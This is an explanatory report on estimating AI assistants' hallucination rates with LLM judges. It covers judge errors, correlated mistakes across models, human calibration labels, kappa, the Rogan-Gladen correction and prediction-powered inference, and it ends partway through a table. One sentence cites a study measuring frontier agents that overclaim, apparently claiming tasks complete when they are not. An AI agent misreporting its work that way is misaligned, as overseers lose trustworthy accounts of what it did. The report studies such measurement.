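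Length matters even when a judge checks one response at a time. A longer response has more claims that the judge could wrongly flag, and its errors may also be harder to spot. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a judge ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a sound one 97% of the time for answers of 128 to 174 characters, but only 80% of the time for the longest tenth. That tenth contained only 31 answers, and the margin of error was about 11 points, so the true decline may be smaller.

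Long answers also contain more real hallucinations. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for an older Llama model, 27% of responses in the shortest fifth were hallucinated, compared with 85% in the longest. If the invented company's flag rate rises after a prompt change that lengthens answers, the assistant may be hallucinating more, the judge may be wrongly flagging more, or both. The company can test the judge by adding well-supported sentences to sound responses and checking whether it flags more of those responses. A fuller test measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for short, medium and long responses, which requires enough human labels in each group.

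### Sound answers flagged as hallucinations

In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues tested citation checkers and measured false-positive rates from 4.3% to 70.2%. The program with the lowest rate only looks up each paper's identifier, and it caught just 22% of the bad citations. Among the language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.0%, and caught 48%. These rates apply only to the prompts and dates tested, since some models' rates changed between May and September.

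Rewording the judge's prompt can by itself change the rate substantially. Kim and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt with four models on 150 citations, and a single model's false-positive rate varied by 10 to 37 percentage points depending on the version. The models' ranking hardly changed, so rewording seems to act much like shifting the threshold. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found similar sensitivity in two small OpenAI models that chose between two answers. Replacing the prompt with an equivalent one changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

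If an edit to the invented judge's prompt raised its false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, the judge would flag another 900 sound responses a week. The flag rate would rise from 12.5% to 21.5% even though the assistant had not changed. A different edit could just as easily lower the flag rate. The company can measure the effect of wording by judging the same stored responses with several paraphrases of the prompt. It then needs labelled responses to choose among the prompts, because the one that produces the fewest flags may do so by missing the most hallucinations.

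A judge that relies on memory also tends to wrongly flag material newer than its training data. Kim and colleagues tested twelve models on 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of them, up from 41.1% on older papers, and eight of the twelve models flagged between 59.5% and 88.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data were more recent, flagged 7.3% and 12.0%. Those data may have included the papers, so the low rates don't prove that these two models handle unfamiliar papers better.

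The support assistant would run into this problem when the company launches a product. If the judge has to rely on memory, it may flag accurate statements about the new headphones, and the flag rate will jump on launch day. Comparing false flags on old and new products would reveal the cause. In Kim and colleagues' tests, reminding models of their training cutoff reduced false flags mostly by making them decline to give a verdict, which leaves more work for people. Giving the judge the current product catalogue addresses the cause, but someone has to keep the catalogue up to date.

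Letting a judge look things up can increase false flags. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases of papers, it caught 96.7% of the bad citations, up from 83.7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 41.1% to 47.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when it could use a citation-checking tool. The models tended to flag a paper as soon as one search found nothing, even though every database lacks some real papers. If each of three databases independently lacks 10% of real papers, a judge that flags a paper missing from any one of them will wrongly flag 27.1% of real papers (1 − 0.9^3), while one that flags only papers missing from all three will wrongly flag 0.1%.

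The invented judge would make the same mistake if it searched the help pages for the headphones' delivery date and stopped before checking the order record. The company can check for this mistake by reading a sample of false flags and noting which sources the judge consulted. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a citation only if every source lacks it or a record contradicts it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person. They also tried a rule-based checker that passed only the citations it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Together, the checker and the model caught 99.0% of the bad citations and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark. A company would have to write and maintain similar rules for its own data.

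### Errors that models share

A judge model will pass a false claim if it makes the same error as the assistant. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider as that model.

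When the judge shares an error with the model it checks, the flag rate falls, and asking more models may not reveal the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an internally consistent error shared by the models leaves no contradiction to detect. A current policy document or a human label can expose the error because neither depends on the models. For the support assistant, checking against documents is cheaper than human labeling, but it only works for claims the documents cover.

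A judge much stronger than the assistant can detect errors that the assistant misses, but upgrading the assistant can reduce this advantage. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) used a judge to compare models' revisions of answers made with and without user feedback. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the revisions, the judge Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version that used feedback in 80.8% of cases, while Qwen3-8B judging its own work did so in 67.6%. When Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, wrote them, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the version that used feedback in only 54.6% of cases. The problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix were also hard for the judge to see. After a company upgrades its assistant, the flag rate could therefore fall partly because the remaining errors are harder for the judge to detect. Checking this requires new labels after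 each upgrade.

### Panels of judges

Companies sometimes run several judges and count their votes. Suppose the invented company uses three, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The benefit depends on how often the judges make the same errors.

| Rule | Overlap in errors | Hallucinated responses flagged | Sound responses flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if two of three do | None beyond chance | 896 | 65 | 9.6% |
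| Flag if any of three does | None beyond chance | 992 | 1,284 | 22.8% |
| Either rule | Complete | 800 | 450 | 12.5% |

If three judges err independently, their majority vote misses fewer hallucinations and wrongly flags fewer correct answers than a single judge does. This benefit disappears if they always make the same errors, because the vote then gives the same verdicts as one judge at three times the cost.

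Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence supported, contradicted or left open another, which is close to a hallucination judge's task. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise it above about 2.6.

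The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. In two further tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about and treated the majority human label as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. The panel did beat the average judge, which scored about 67.5%, so it may help a company that has no labels to identify the best judge.

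Asking the same model several times adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the estimated correlation between repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A different kind of judge can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared decision models with language models that write out their reasoning. The language models repeated 96.0% of the errors about which the decision model jev was most confident, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Sending jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even with the ideal threshold. The judges graded essays, chatbot replies and similar work against a rubric, and mistakes in the human grades could account for part of the overlap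 in errors.

Before paying for a second judge, the company can run both on labelled responses and count the hallucinations that both miss. If each judge misses 20% and their errors are independent, both would miss 4%, or 40 of 1,000 hallucinated responses. If they both miss 150, the second judge adds little. A program that compares dates and prices with the order record is more likely than a second judge to catch errors the first one misses, but it takes work to build and checks only those claims.

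### Verdicts that change on a rerun

The same judge can also give different verdicts when it grades the same response twice. One cause is temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature is free, but some models don't allow it. Rao and Callison-Burch, for example, had to run GPT-5.6 Luna at temperature 1.

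Setting a judge's temperature to 0 doesn't remove all the variation in its verdicts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at that setting without changing the model version. Verdicts flipped at rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Changes in how cloud servers batch requests and round numbers may be the cause, but Ayyagari did not test this.

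These judges were choosing between two answers, and their verdicts are least stable when the two are closely matched. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes for two closely matched models changed on an identical rerun, although the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Changing the judge moved the overall score by up to four points.

Verdicts on single outputs may be more consistent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to decide whether agents had admitted leaving a task incomplete. The judge assessed each of 774 runs eight times, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. The main rates changed by less than one percentage point.

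Suppose 3% of the hypothetical judge's 10,000 verdicts changed between two runs, and the changes were equally likely to go either way. Of the 1,250 original flags, about 150 (12%) would disappear, and about 150 new ones would appear. The total number of flags would typically differ by about 17 (the square root of the 300 changed verdicts), which moves the flag rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. The dashboard would look almost the same, but a gate that blocks flagged responses would block a noticeably different set.

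Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns to measure this instability. The company could rerun the judge on a sample, then take a majority vote only for responses whose scores fall near the threshold. Close cases can require many votes. Yagubyan found that it took a majority vote over 11 runs, on average, to match the result of 50 runs with 95% probability. Those tests used two older models, the default temperature and pairs of answers of similar quality, so a hallucination judge may need fewer runs. Repeated votes cannot correct an error that the judge makes every time.

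## Checking the judge against human labels

The invented company's judge is assumed to have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. A real company has to estimate both by having people label some of the responses the judge has already checked. These labeled responses form the calibration set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats such a set as essential because a company can't correct a flag rate for the judge's errors without one. Each feature needs its own calibration set, since a judge that handles refund questions well may do badly on summaries.

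### Building a calibration set

The labellers need a written definition of hallucination that includes borderline examples. Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 claims that their checker rejected on its first pass. Of these, 284 contradicted the guidelines, 235 were consistent with them, 50 matched an outside source without contradicting the guidelines, and 37 followed a different edition. Only the first group counted as hallucinations, so the checker's precision was 47%. The support assistant's definition covers outdated and unsupported statements, so it would probably also include the last two groups, which would raise the precision to 61%.

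The company then draws one random sample from the flagged responses and another from the passed ones. Labellers see each response with the logged evidence and the current policy, but they shouldn't see the judge's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how strongly a model's suggestions influence people. In the study, 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations, some with a model's suggested labels. GPT-4's F1 score against the human labels was 0.47 when the crowdworkers worked alone and 0.79 when they saw its suggestions. They assigned one rare theme to 4 excerpts without suggestions and to 19 with them.

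The annotators also agreed with each other more. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five annotators chose 38% of them, up from 8%. The effect may be smaller for hallucination checks, because facts like refund deadlines are less subjective than themes, and trained staff may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But hiding the judge's verdict has no downside, and the suggestions didn't save time in this experiment.

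Two people should label each response independently, then settle their disagreements by going back to the evidence. The company can use part of the labeled set to adjust the judge's prompt and threshold, and keep the rest for measurement only. If it uses the same responses for both, it may choose a prompt that suits only those responses. Near-identical responses should stay in the same part. They also make a set look more informative than it is. In the cardiology study, only 160 of the 606 rejected claims were distinct, because the same claims recurred across runs and search methods.

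### Labelling what the judge passed

Suppose the company labels 250 of the week's 1,250 flagged responses and finds hallucinations in 160. The judge's precision is then about 64%, but these labels don't show how many hallucinated responses it missed. The labellers would have found the same 160 whether the judge had missed 200 that week, giving a sensitivity of 0.80, or 2,000, giving 0.29.

So the company also labels 350 of the 8,750 passed responses and finds hallucinations in 8.

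| | Labelled | Hallucinated | Sound | Responses that each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 160 | 90 | 5 |
| Passed | 350 | 8 | 342 | 25 |

Each label needs a weight because the company labelled 1 in 5 flagged responses but only 1 in 25 passed ones. Without weights, the labels give a true rate of 28% (168 of 600), a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.79, all of which are wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction methods for a labelled set chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, which this one was not.

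Let N_F and N_P be the numbers of flagged and passed responses, f the share of labelled flagged responses that contain a hallucination, and m the same share for passed responses. The estimated number of hallucinated responses is N_F × f + N_P × m, and therefore

sensitivity = N_F × f / (N_F × f + N_P × m)

specificity = N_P × (1 − m) / (N_P × (1 − m) + N_F × (1 − f)).

In the company's labels, the 160 flagged hallucinations represent 800 responses and the 8 missed ones represent 200. Weighting the labels this way recovers the sensitivity of 0.80 and the specificity of 0.95.

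The estimate of sensitivity depends heavily on those eight misses. The 95% confidence interval for 8 out of 350 runs from 1.2% to 4.4%, or roughly 100 to 390 missed responses a week, which puts the sensitivity between 0.67 and 0.89. A plain random sample of 600 responses would include about 525 passed ones and measure sensitivity slightly better, but the error in the specificity would more than double. A company that mainly worries about misses should use most of its labels on passed responses.

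A second judge can help to find the misses. Masimov and colleagues had a stronger model recheck 300 claims that their checker had accepted, and it disputed 11. A cardiology study needs a doctor's judgement, so a practising internist reviewed all 11 disputed claims and 89 random ones from the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. The internist found errors in 3 of the disputed claims and 2 of the others. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

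(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 3.2%,

with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. Pooling the 100 reviews would give 5.0%, because the disputed claims make up 11% of the reviews but under 4% of the accepted claims. The paper says that pooling would overstate the rate roughly threefold, but its own counts give a factor of 1.6.

The 3.2% is the share of accepted claims that were wrong, not the share of hallucinations that the checker missed, so it doesn't show that the checker catches most errors. Masimov and colleagues project about 452 wrong claims among the 14,274 accepted ones. The checker caught 284 hallucinations, which implies a sensitivity of about 39%, or between 23% and 75% given the interval around the 3.2%. This estimate is rough because the internist judged accepted claims on clinical correctness, while the audit compared rejected claims with the guidelines.

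### Agreement and kappa

Many companies summarise a judge's quality as the percentage of cases where it agrees with people. Like overall accuracy, this figure can be high for a judge that passes everything when hallucinations are rare. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own flag rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The next table applies both measures to the invented judge, with its sensitivity and specificity unchanged, as the true rate falls.

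| True rate | Agreement, invented judge | Agreement, judge that passes everything | Kappa, invented judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 90% | 0.68 |
| 2% | 94.7% | 98% | 0.36 |

As hallucinations become rarer, the judge's raw agreement with human labels rises and its kappa falls, even if the judge is just as good at detecting them. A team that improved its assistant could therefore see kappa fall by half and wrongly conclude that the judge had broken.

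Kappa can even be negative when two raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, two sets of ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases but had a kappa of −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell into one category. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives. One of them, PABAK, is 2 × p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement. PABAK doesn't drop sharply when most ratings fall into one category, but a judge that passed every output would still score 0.96 if the true hallucination rate were 2%.

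*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that agreement measures measure the wrong thing when the human labels are the standard, and recommends balanced accuracy instead. The invented judge's balanced accuracy is 0.875 in every row of the table. The company should still report sensitivity and specificity separately, because pplx and gpt-6-sol tied on balanced accuracy but made opposite errors.

A single agreement figure can also hide which verdicts are unreliable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people judged claims without seeing the labels an automatic fact-checker had given them. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. These figures probably overstate the fact-checker's accuracy, because they leave out the claims the two people disagreed on, which are likely to be the hardest.

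Agreement statistics are more useful for comparing two labellers when neither is the standard. Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 of the ordering agent's conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, and they agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%. Because both found defects in only a minority of conversations, they would be expected to agree on 74% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.61 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.83). The interval is wide because the labellers found so few defects, and only 8 of those were found by both.

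### When the labellers are wrong

In seven of the eight conversations where those readers disagreed, one reader found a real defect that the other missed. The reader who found nine therefore missed six or seven of at least 15 real defects. Both readers may have missed other defects.

Errors like these distort the judge's measured performance. If the invented company's labellers overlook one hallucination in five, regardless of the judge's verdict, the hallucination rate measured from their labels falls from 10% to 8%. The judge's measured precision falls from 64% to 51%, because 160 of its correct flags are counted as false alarms. Its measured sensitivity stays at 0.80, because the labellers overlook the same share of caught and missed hallucinations. If they mostly overlook the subtle ones that the judge also misses, its sensitivity will look too high. Labelling twice reduces both problems,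 provided the company checks why the labellers disagreed.

Human labellers can disagree even when they are experts. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims from weather reports and often disagreed. One judge model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This suggests the model could stand in for a fourth meteorologist, but it doesn't show that the model's labels or the meteorologists' labels are correct.

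When OpenAI validated the grader behind its GPT-5 production figures, people agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people had. This is reasonable evidence that some of the disagreements were human errors, and that treating the human labels as the truth would understate the grader's accuracy.

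OpenAI's comparison of its grader with human reviewers doesn't establish how accurate the grader was. The two agreed on 75% of claims. If the grader was right in, say, 60% of the disputes and the people in the rest, the grader's accuracy was at most 90% and the people's at most 85%, because some of the verdicts they shared may have been wrong. OpenAI's account doesn't give the actual share of disputes in which the grader was right, the number of claims, or separate rates for false alarms and misses. It also doesn't specify whether the people who inspected the disputes knew which verdict came from the grader. People checked only claims that the grader had extracted, so the test could not reveal false statements that the grader had skipped.

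The agreement rate also depends on the mix of claims in the sample. In the production comparison, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims as incorrect. If the sample were drawn at random from those claims, 25% disagreement would mean that people rejected at least 12% of all claims after the grader had accepted them. That fits poorly with a grader that finds more errors than people do. The sample probably contained a larger share of flagged claims than ordinary traffic does, in which case agreement on ordinary traffic would differ from 75%.

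### Settling disagreements with evidence

A majority vote is a poor way to settle whether a source supports a claim. Suppose two labellers read the help page on exchanges and mark the assistant's five-day refund promise as unsupported, while a third finds it on the refunds page. The vote would mark the promise as unsupported, even though the third labeller can quote the sentence that supports it.

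In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators label each claim and record the passage they relied on. A "supported" or "refuted" label overrides any number of "not enough information" labels, and two further annotators discuss the cases that the rules can't settle. When two other people relabelled 50 claims, all the labels matched on 94% of them. They received the original passage, though, so this tested how people read the evidence, not whether the first annotators had missed better evidence.

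A judge can also supply evidence. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports from their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among them, most containing a planted error. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of these right. In later rounds, a model that disagreed with the current label had to submit its evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three rounds with increasingly capable models. The three rounds took about half as much expert time as the original labelling.

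The first round also shows where this method fails. On 40 of the known-answer claims, the specialist was initially wrong and the model was right, and the specialist corrected 32 of those answers. On another 23, the specialist was initially right and the model was wrong, and the specialist gave up a correct answer on 4. Both were initially wrong on another 16, and the specialist corrected none of those answers.

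To reconcile these results with the advice to hide the judge's verdict, the company can have labellers decide without seeing it, then compare their evidence with the judge's wherever the two disagree. Labellers should also recheck some cases where everyone agreed. Reviewing only disputes can raise the judge's measured accuracy but never lower it, because an error that the judge and the labellers share still counts as a success. When Huang and colleagues reviewed their checker's disagreements with the SciFact benchmark, the checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

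The cardiology audit had the opposite bias. The internist reviewed only the claims that the audit had provisionally marked as hallucinations, and overturned a few. The second model also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had cleared as consistent with the guidelines. Some of those may be real hallucinations, which would make the checker's precision higher than reported.

### Qualifying a judge before using it

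Some researchers test several judges on labelled examples and use only the best. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluClear* for agents that operate phone apps by reading and tapping the screen. They collected the agents' apparent failures and labelled each with up to three of eight hallucination types. They also kept some actions that were sound but differed from the reference answer, to catch judges that only check for a match.

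Seven candidate judges then classified every example. A judge's credibility score was the share of examples for which it chose an accepted label. This test is stricter than the final task, where a judge only decides whether there is a hallucination. Three of the judges then estimated the hallucination rates of three agents on a separate pool of error-prone tasks.

| Judge | Credibility | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
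|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 | 0.814 | 57.5% | 54.5% | 41.3% |
| Seed-1.8 | 0.688 | 56.6% | 39.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.600 | 56.7% | 41.8% | 40.2% |

The judges nearly agree on the first agent but differ by up to 15 points on the second. Publishing the credibility scores beside the rates lets readers see which judge to trust more, but they can't tell from a single score whether the true rate is higher or lower than the estimate.

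The scores may also be somewhat generous. When several judges failed the same example, the annotators reviewed the judges' reasoning and accepted the judges' label if everyone found it reasonable. Jin and colleagues defend this as a way to improve the labels, and it resembles the audits in *DeepFact*. They also refined the judges' prompts over several rounds on the same examples, so a fairer score would come from held-out examples that weren't used to revise the labels or the prompts.

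Jin and colleagues compared results across annotators to look for inconsistent labelling. Seed-1.8 detected hallucinations with 84.0% accuracy on one annotator's examples and 62.4% on another's, while Gemini-3 scored about 90% on both. Since each annotator labelled different examples, Seed-1.8's gap could come from harder examples or from a different reading of the rules. Having two people label some of the same examples would distinguish between these explanations.

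A judge that qualifies on a benchmark can still have low precision in production. Gemini-3's precision on these examples was 91%, but its published scores imply that about two-thirds of the examples contained a hallucination and that it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the rest. If its error rates were the same on the invented assistant's traffic, where only 10% of responses contain a hallucination, its precision would be about 35%.

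## Estimating the true rate from the flag rate

The invented company's judge flagged 12.5% of the week's responses, but only 10% of the week's responses contain a hallucination. A real company sees only the flag rate and has to estimate the true rate from it. Once it has measured the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

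### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Some flags fall on hallucinated responses and the rest on sound ones. If p is the flag rate, θ the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × θ.

The first term is the flag rate the judge would produce if no response contained a hallucination, which is 5% for the invented judge. Each percentage point of true hallucinations then adds only 0.75 points to the flag rate. Subtracting the first term and dividing by the factor in front of θ gives the correction:

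θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

For the support assistant, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%.

The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), which is 20% for this judge. Below that point the flag rate is too high, and above it the flag rate is too low. Near that point, the correction changes little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, used a classifier that flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, which the correction raised to 26.5%. The change was small because the flag rate was close to 25%, where the errors of a classifier with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity cancel. The study attributes the small change to the high specificity, but if the same classifier had flagged 10% of the add-ons, the corrected rate would have been 5.5%.

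### How uncertain the estimate is

If the company considers only the size of its traffic sample, 10,000 responses give a 95% interval of 11.9% to 13.1% for the flag rate. That interval looks precise but excludes the true rate of 10%. An interval for the true rate also has to include the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which the company has estimated from a limited number of labels. The usual approximation for the variance is

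Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/n_H + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n_S ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of judged responses, and n_H and n_S are the numbers of hallucinated and sound responses in the calibration set.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 hallucinated responses, of which the judge flagged 80, and 500 sound responses, of which it flagged 25. The three terms in the square brackets are then as follows.

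| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Judged sample (10,000 responses) | 0.000011 | 11% |
| Sensitivity (100 labels) | 0.000016 | 15% |
| Specificity (500 labels) | 0.000077 | 74% |

The 95% interval is 10% plus or minus 2.7 points. Judging unlimited traffic would narrow the margin to just 2.5 points, because it removes only the first term. Labelling another 500 sound responses would narrow it to 2.1 points. Specificity matters most here because nine in ten responses are sound, so a small error in the false-positive rate affects many responses.

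In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues build the interval from this formula after adding one success and one failure to each calibration group and about two of each to the judged sample. They then shift the centre of the interval slightly. These additions matter most for small calibration sets. If a judge caught all 20 hallucinated responses in a set, the unadjusted formula would treat its sensitivity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty. The adjusted estimate is 21 out of 22, or 0.95. For the support assistant's larger set, the adjusted interval is 7.2% to 12.7%, almost the same as before.

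Lee and colleagues tested this in simulations with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. Intervals based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time. They also contained it close to 95% of the time on real data, where GPT-4.1-mini judged which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, but those intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

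### Dividing the labels

The width also depends on how the company divides its labels between hallucinated and sound responses. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this. They count a correct answer as the positive case, so their sensitivity is the specificity of a hallucination judge. With hallucinations as the positive case, their rule becomes

n_H / n_S ≈ p/(1 − p) × √((1 − Se)/(1 − Sp)).

For the support assistant, the ratio is 0.29, so 600 labels would divide into 133 hallucinated responses and 467 sound ones. The margin would be 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 for an equal split. The rule is an approximation for accurate judges, and the example's split of 100 and 500 is slightly closer to the best split than 133 and 467.

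Applying the rule requires rough values for the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten labels of each type. That may be too few for a good judge, since a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would flag none of ten sound responses 60% of the time.

The rule is also hard to follow in practice, because the company doesn't know which responses contain hallucinations until someone has labelled them. At a true rate of 10%, it would have to label about 1,000 random responses to find 100 with hallucinations. It could find them faster by labelling more of the flagged responses, but it would then need the weighting described earlier. The rule is easiest to follow when a company already has a large pool of labelled responses and wants to measure a new judge on some of them.

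### When labels alone do better

A company that has labelled a random sample of responses could also ignore the judge and report the share labelled as hallucinations. Suppose it labels 600 responses and finds 60 hallucinations. Its estimate is then 10%, plus or minus 2.4 points. If it instead uses the same 600 labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, then corrects the flag rate for another 10,000 judged responses, the margin is 2.7 points, which is less precise than using the labels alone.

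Lee and colleagues work out when the correction has the smaller variance. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q and the company has unlimited judged traffic, the correction wins when

θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

At a true rate of 50%, q has to exceed 0.854. The threshold rises to 0.929 at 10% and 0.981 at 2%, so a judge has to be very accurate to help in a product that rarely hallucinates. In their ICML 2026 poster, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues report that none of the judges they evaluated on chatbot preferences reached the favourable region, although stronger judges came closer. Judging preferences is more subjective than checking a refund date, so a good hallucination judge may do better.

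The comparison applies only to labels drawn at random from the traffic the company wants to measure. If the labels are from an earlier month, their average estimates the hallucination rate for that month. The company can still use them in the Rogan-Gladen correction if the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two approaches. It starts from the rate that people found in the labelled sample, then uses the judge to check whether that sample was unusually good or bad. The estimate is

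human rate in labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in unlabelled traffic − flag rate in labelled sample),

where λ (lambda) controls how much weight the judge gets. Plain PPI sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance, and setting λ to 0 would leave the labels alone.

Suppose the company's 600 random responses include 66 hallucinations (11%), and the judge flags 84 of them (14%). In the other 10,000 responses, it flags 12.5%. The labelled sample apparently has a slightly higher hallucination rate than usual, since its flag rate is 1.5 points higher. Plain PPI subtracts the whole difference from 11% and gives 9.5%. With the best λ for this judge, 0.58, PPI++ subtracts 0.9 points and gives 10.1%.

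The company doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity to make this adjustment. A judge that flags too much does so in both samples, so subtracting one flag rate from the other cancels the excess on average. The adjustment is useful as long as the judge flags hallucinated responses more often than sound ones.

For large samples, the best λ is close to the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination minus the share of passed responses that do. For the invented judge, those shares are 64% and 2.3%, a difference of 0.62. The best λ is slightly lower, at 0.58, because the unlabelled traffic is also a finite sample. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that λ approaches zero as a judge gets closer to guessing. PPI++ then relies almost entirely on the human labels, while the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a number close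 to zero.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues prove that, for large samples and randomly drawn labels, plain PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ has an even smaller variance, and no standard estimator has a smaller one when verdicts and labels are both yes or no. The company can match the precision of PPI++ without choosing λ by weighting flagged and passed responses separately, as in the earlier calculation with 250 flagged and 350 passed. That split also gives a smaller margin of error than 600 random labels would, about 1.6 points, because it puts more labels on the flagged responses, where the outcome is least certain.

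Chen and colleagues compared the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as labels, used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI, and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++. An interval 0.96 wide covers nearly every possible win rate. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 labels, but by the usual formula those labels alone would give an interval no wider than 0.26. The judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity that summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, and they seem to have improved even the PPI++ estimates little.

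The invented judge is more useful. With 600 random labels, PPI++ gives a margin of 1.8 points, which would take about 1,065 labels without a judge. Even with unlimited traffic, the 600 labels would only match the margin of about 1,120 labels without a judge, so this judge can save the company at most a little under half of its labelling.

PPI's greater efficiency depends on having labels from the traffic being measured. Suppose the company reuses a large set of labels from a period when the true rate was 20%, and the rate has since fallen to 10%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are still 0.80 and 0.95.

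| Method | Margin with 600 current random labels | Estimate with the old labels (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | ±2.4 points | 20% |
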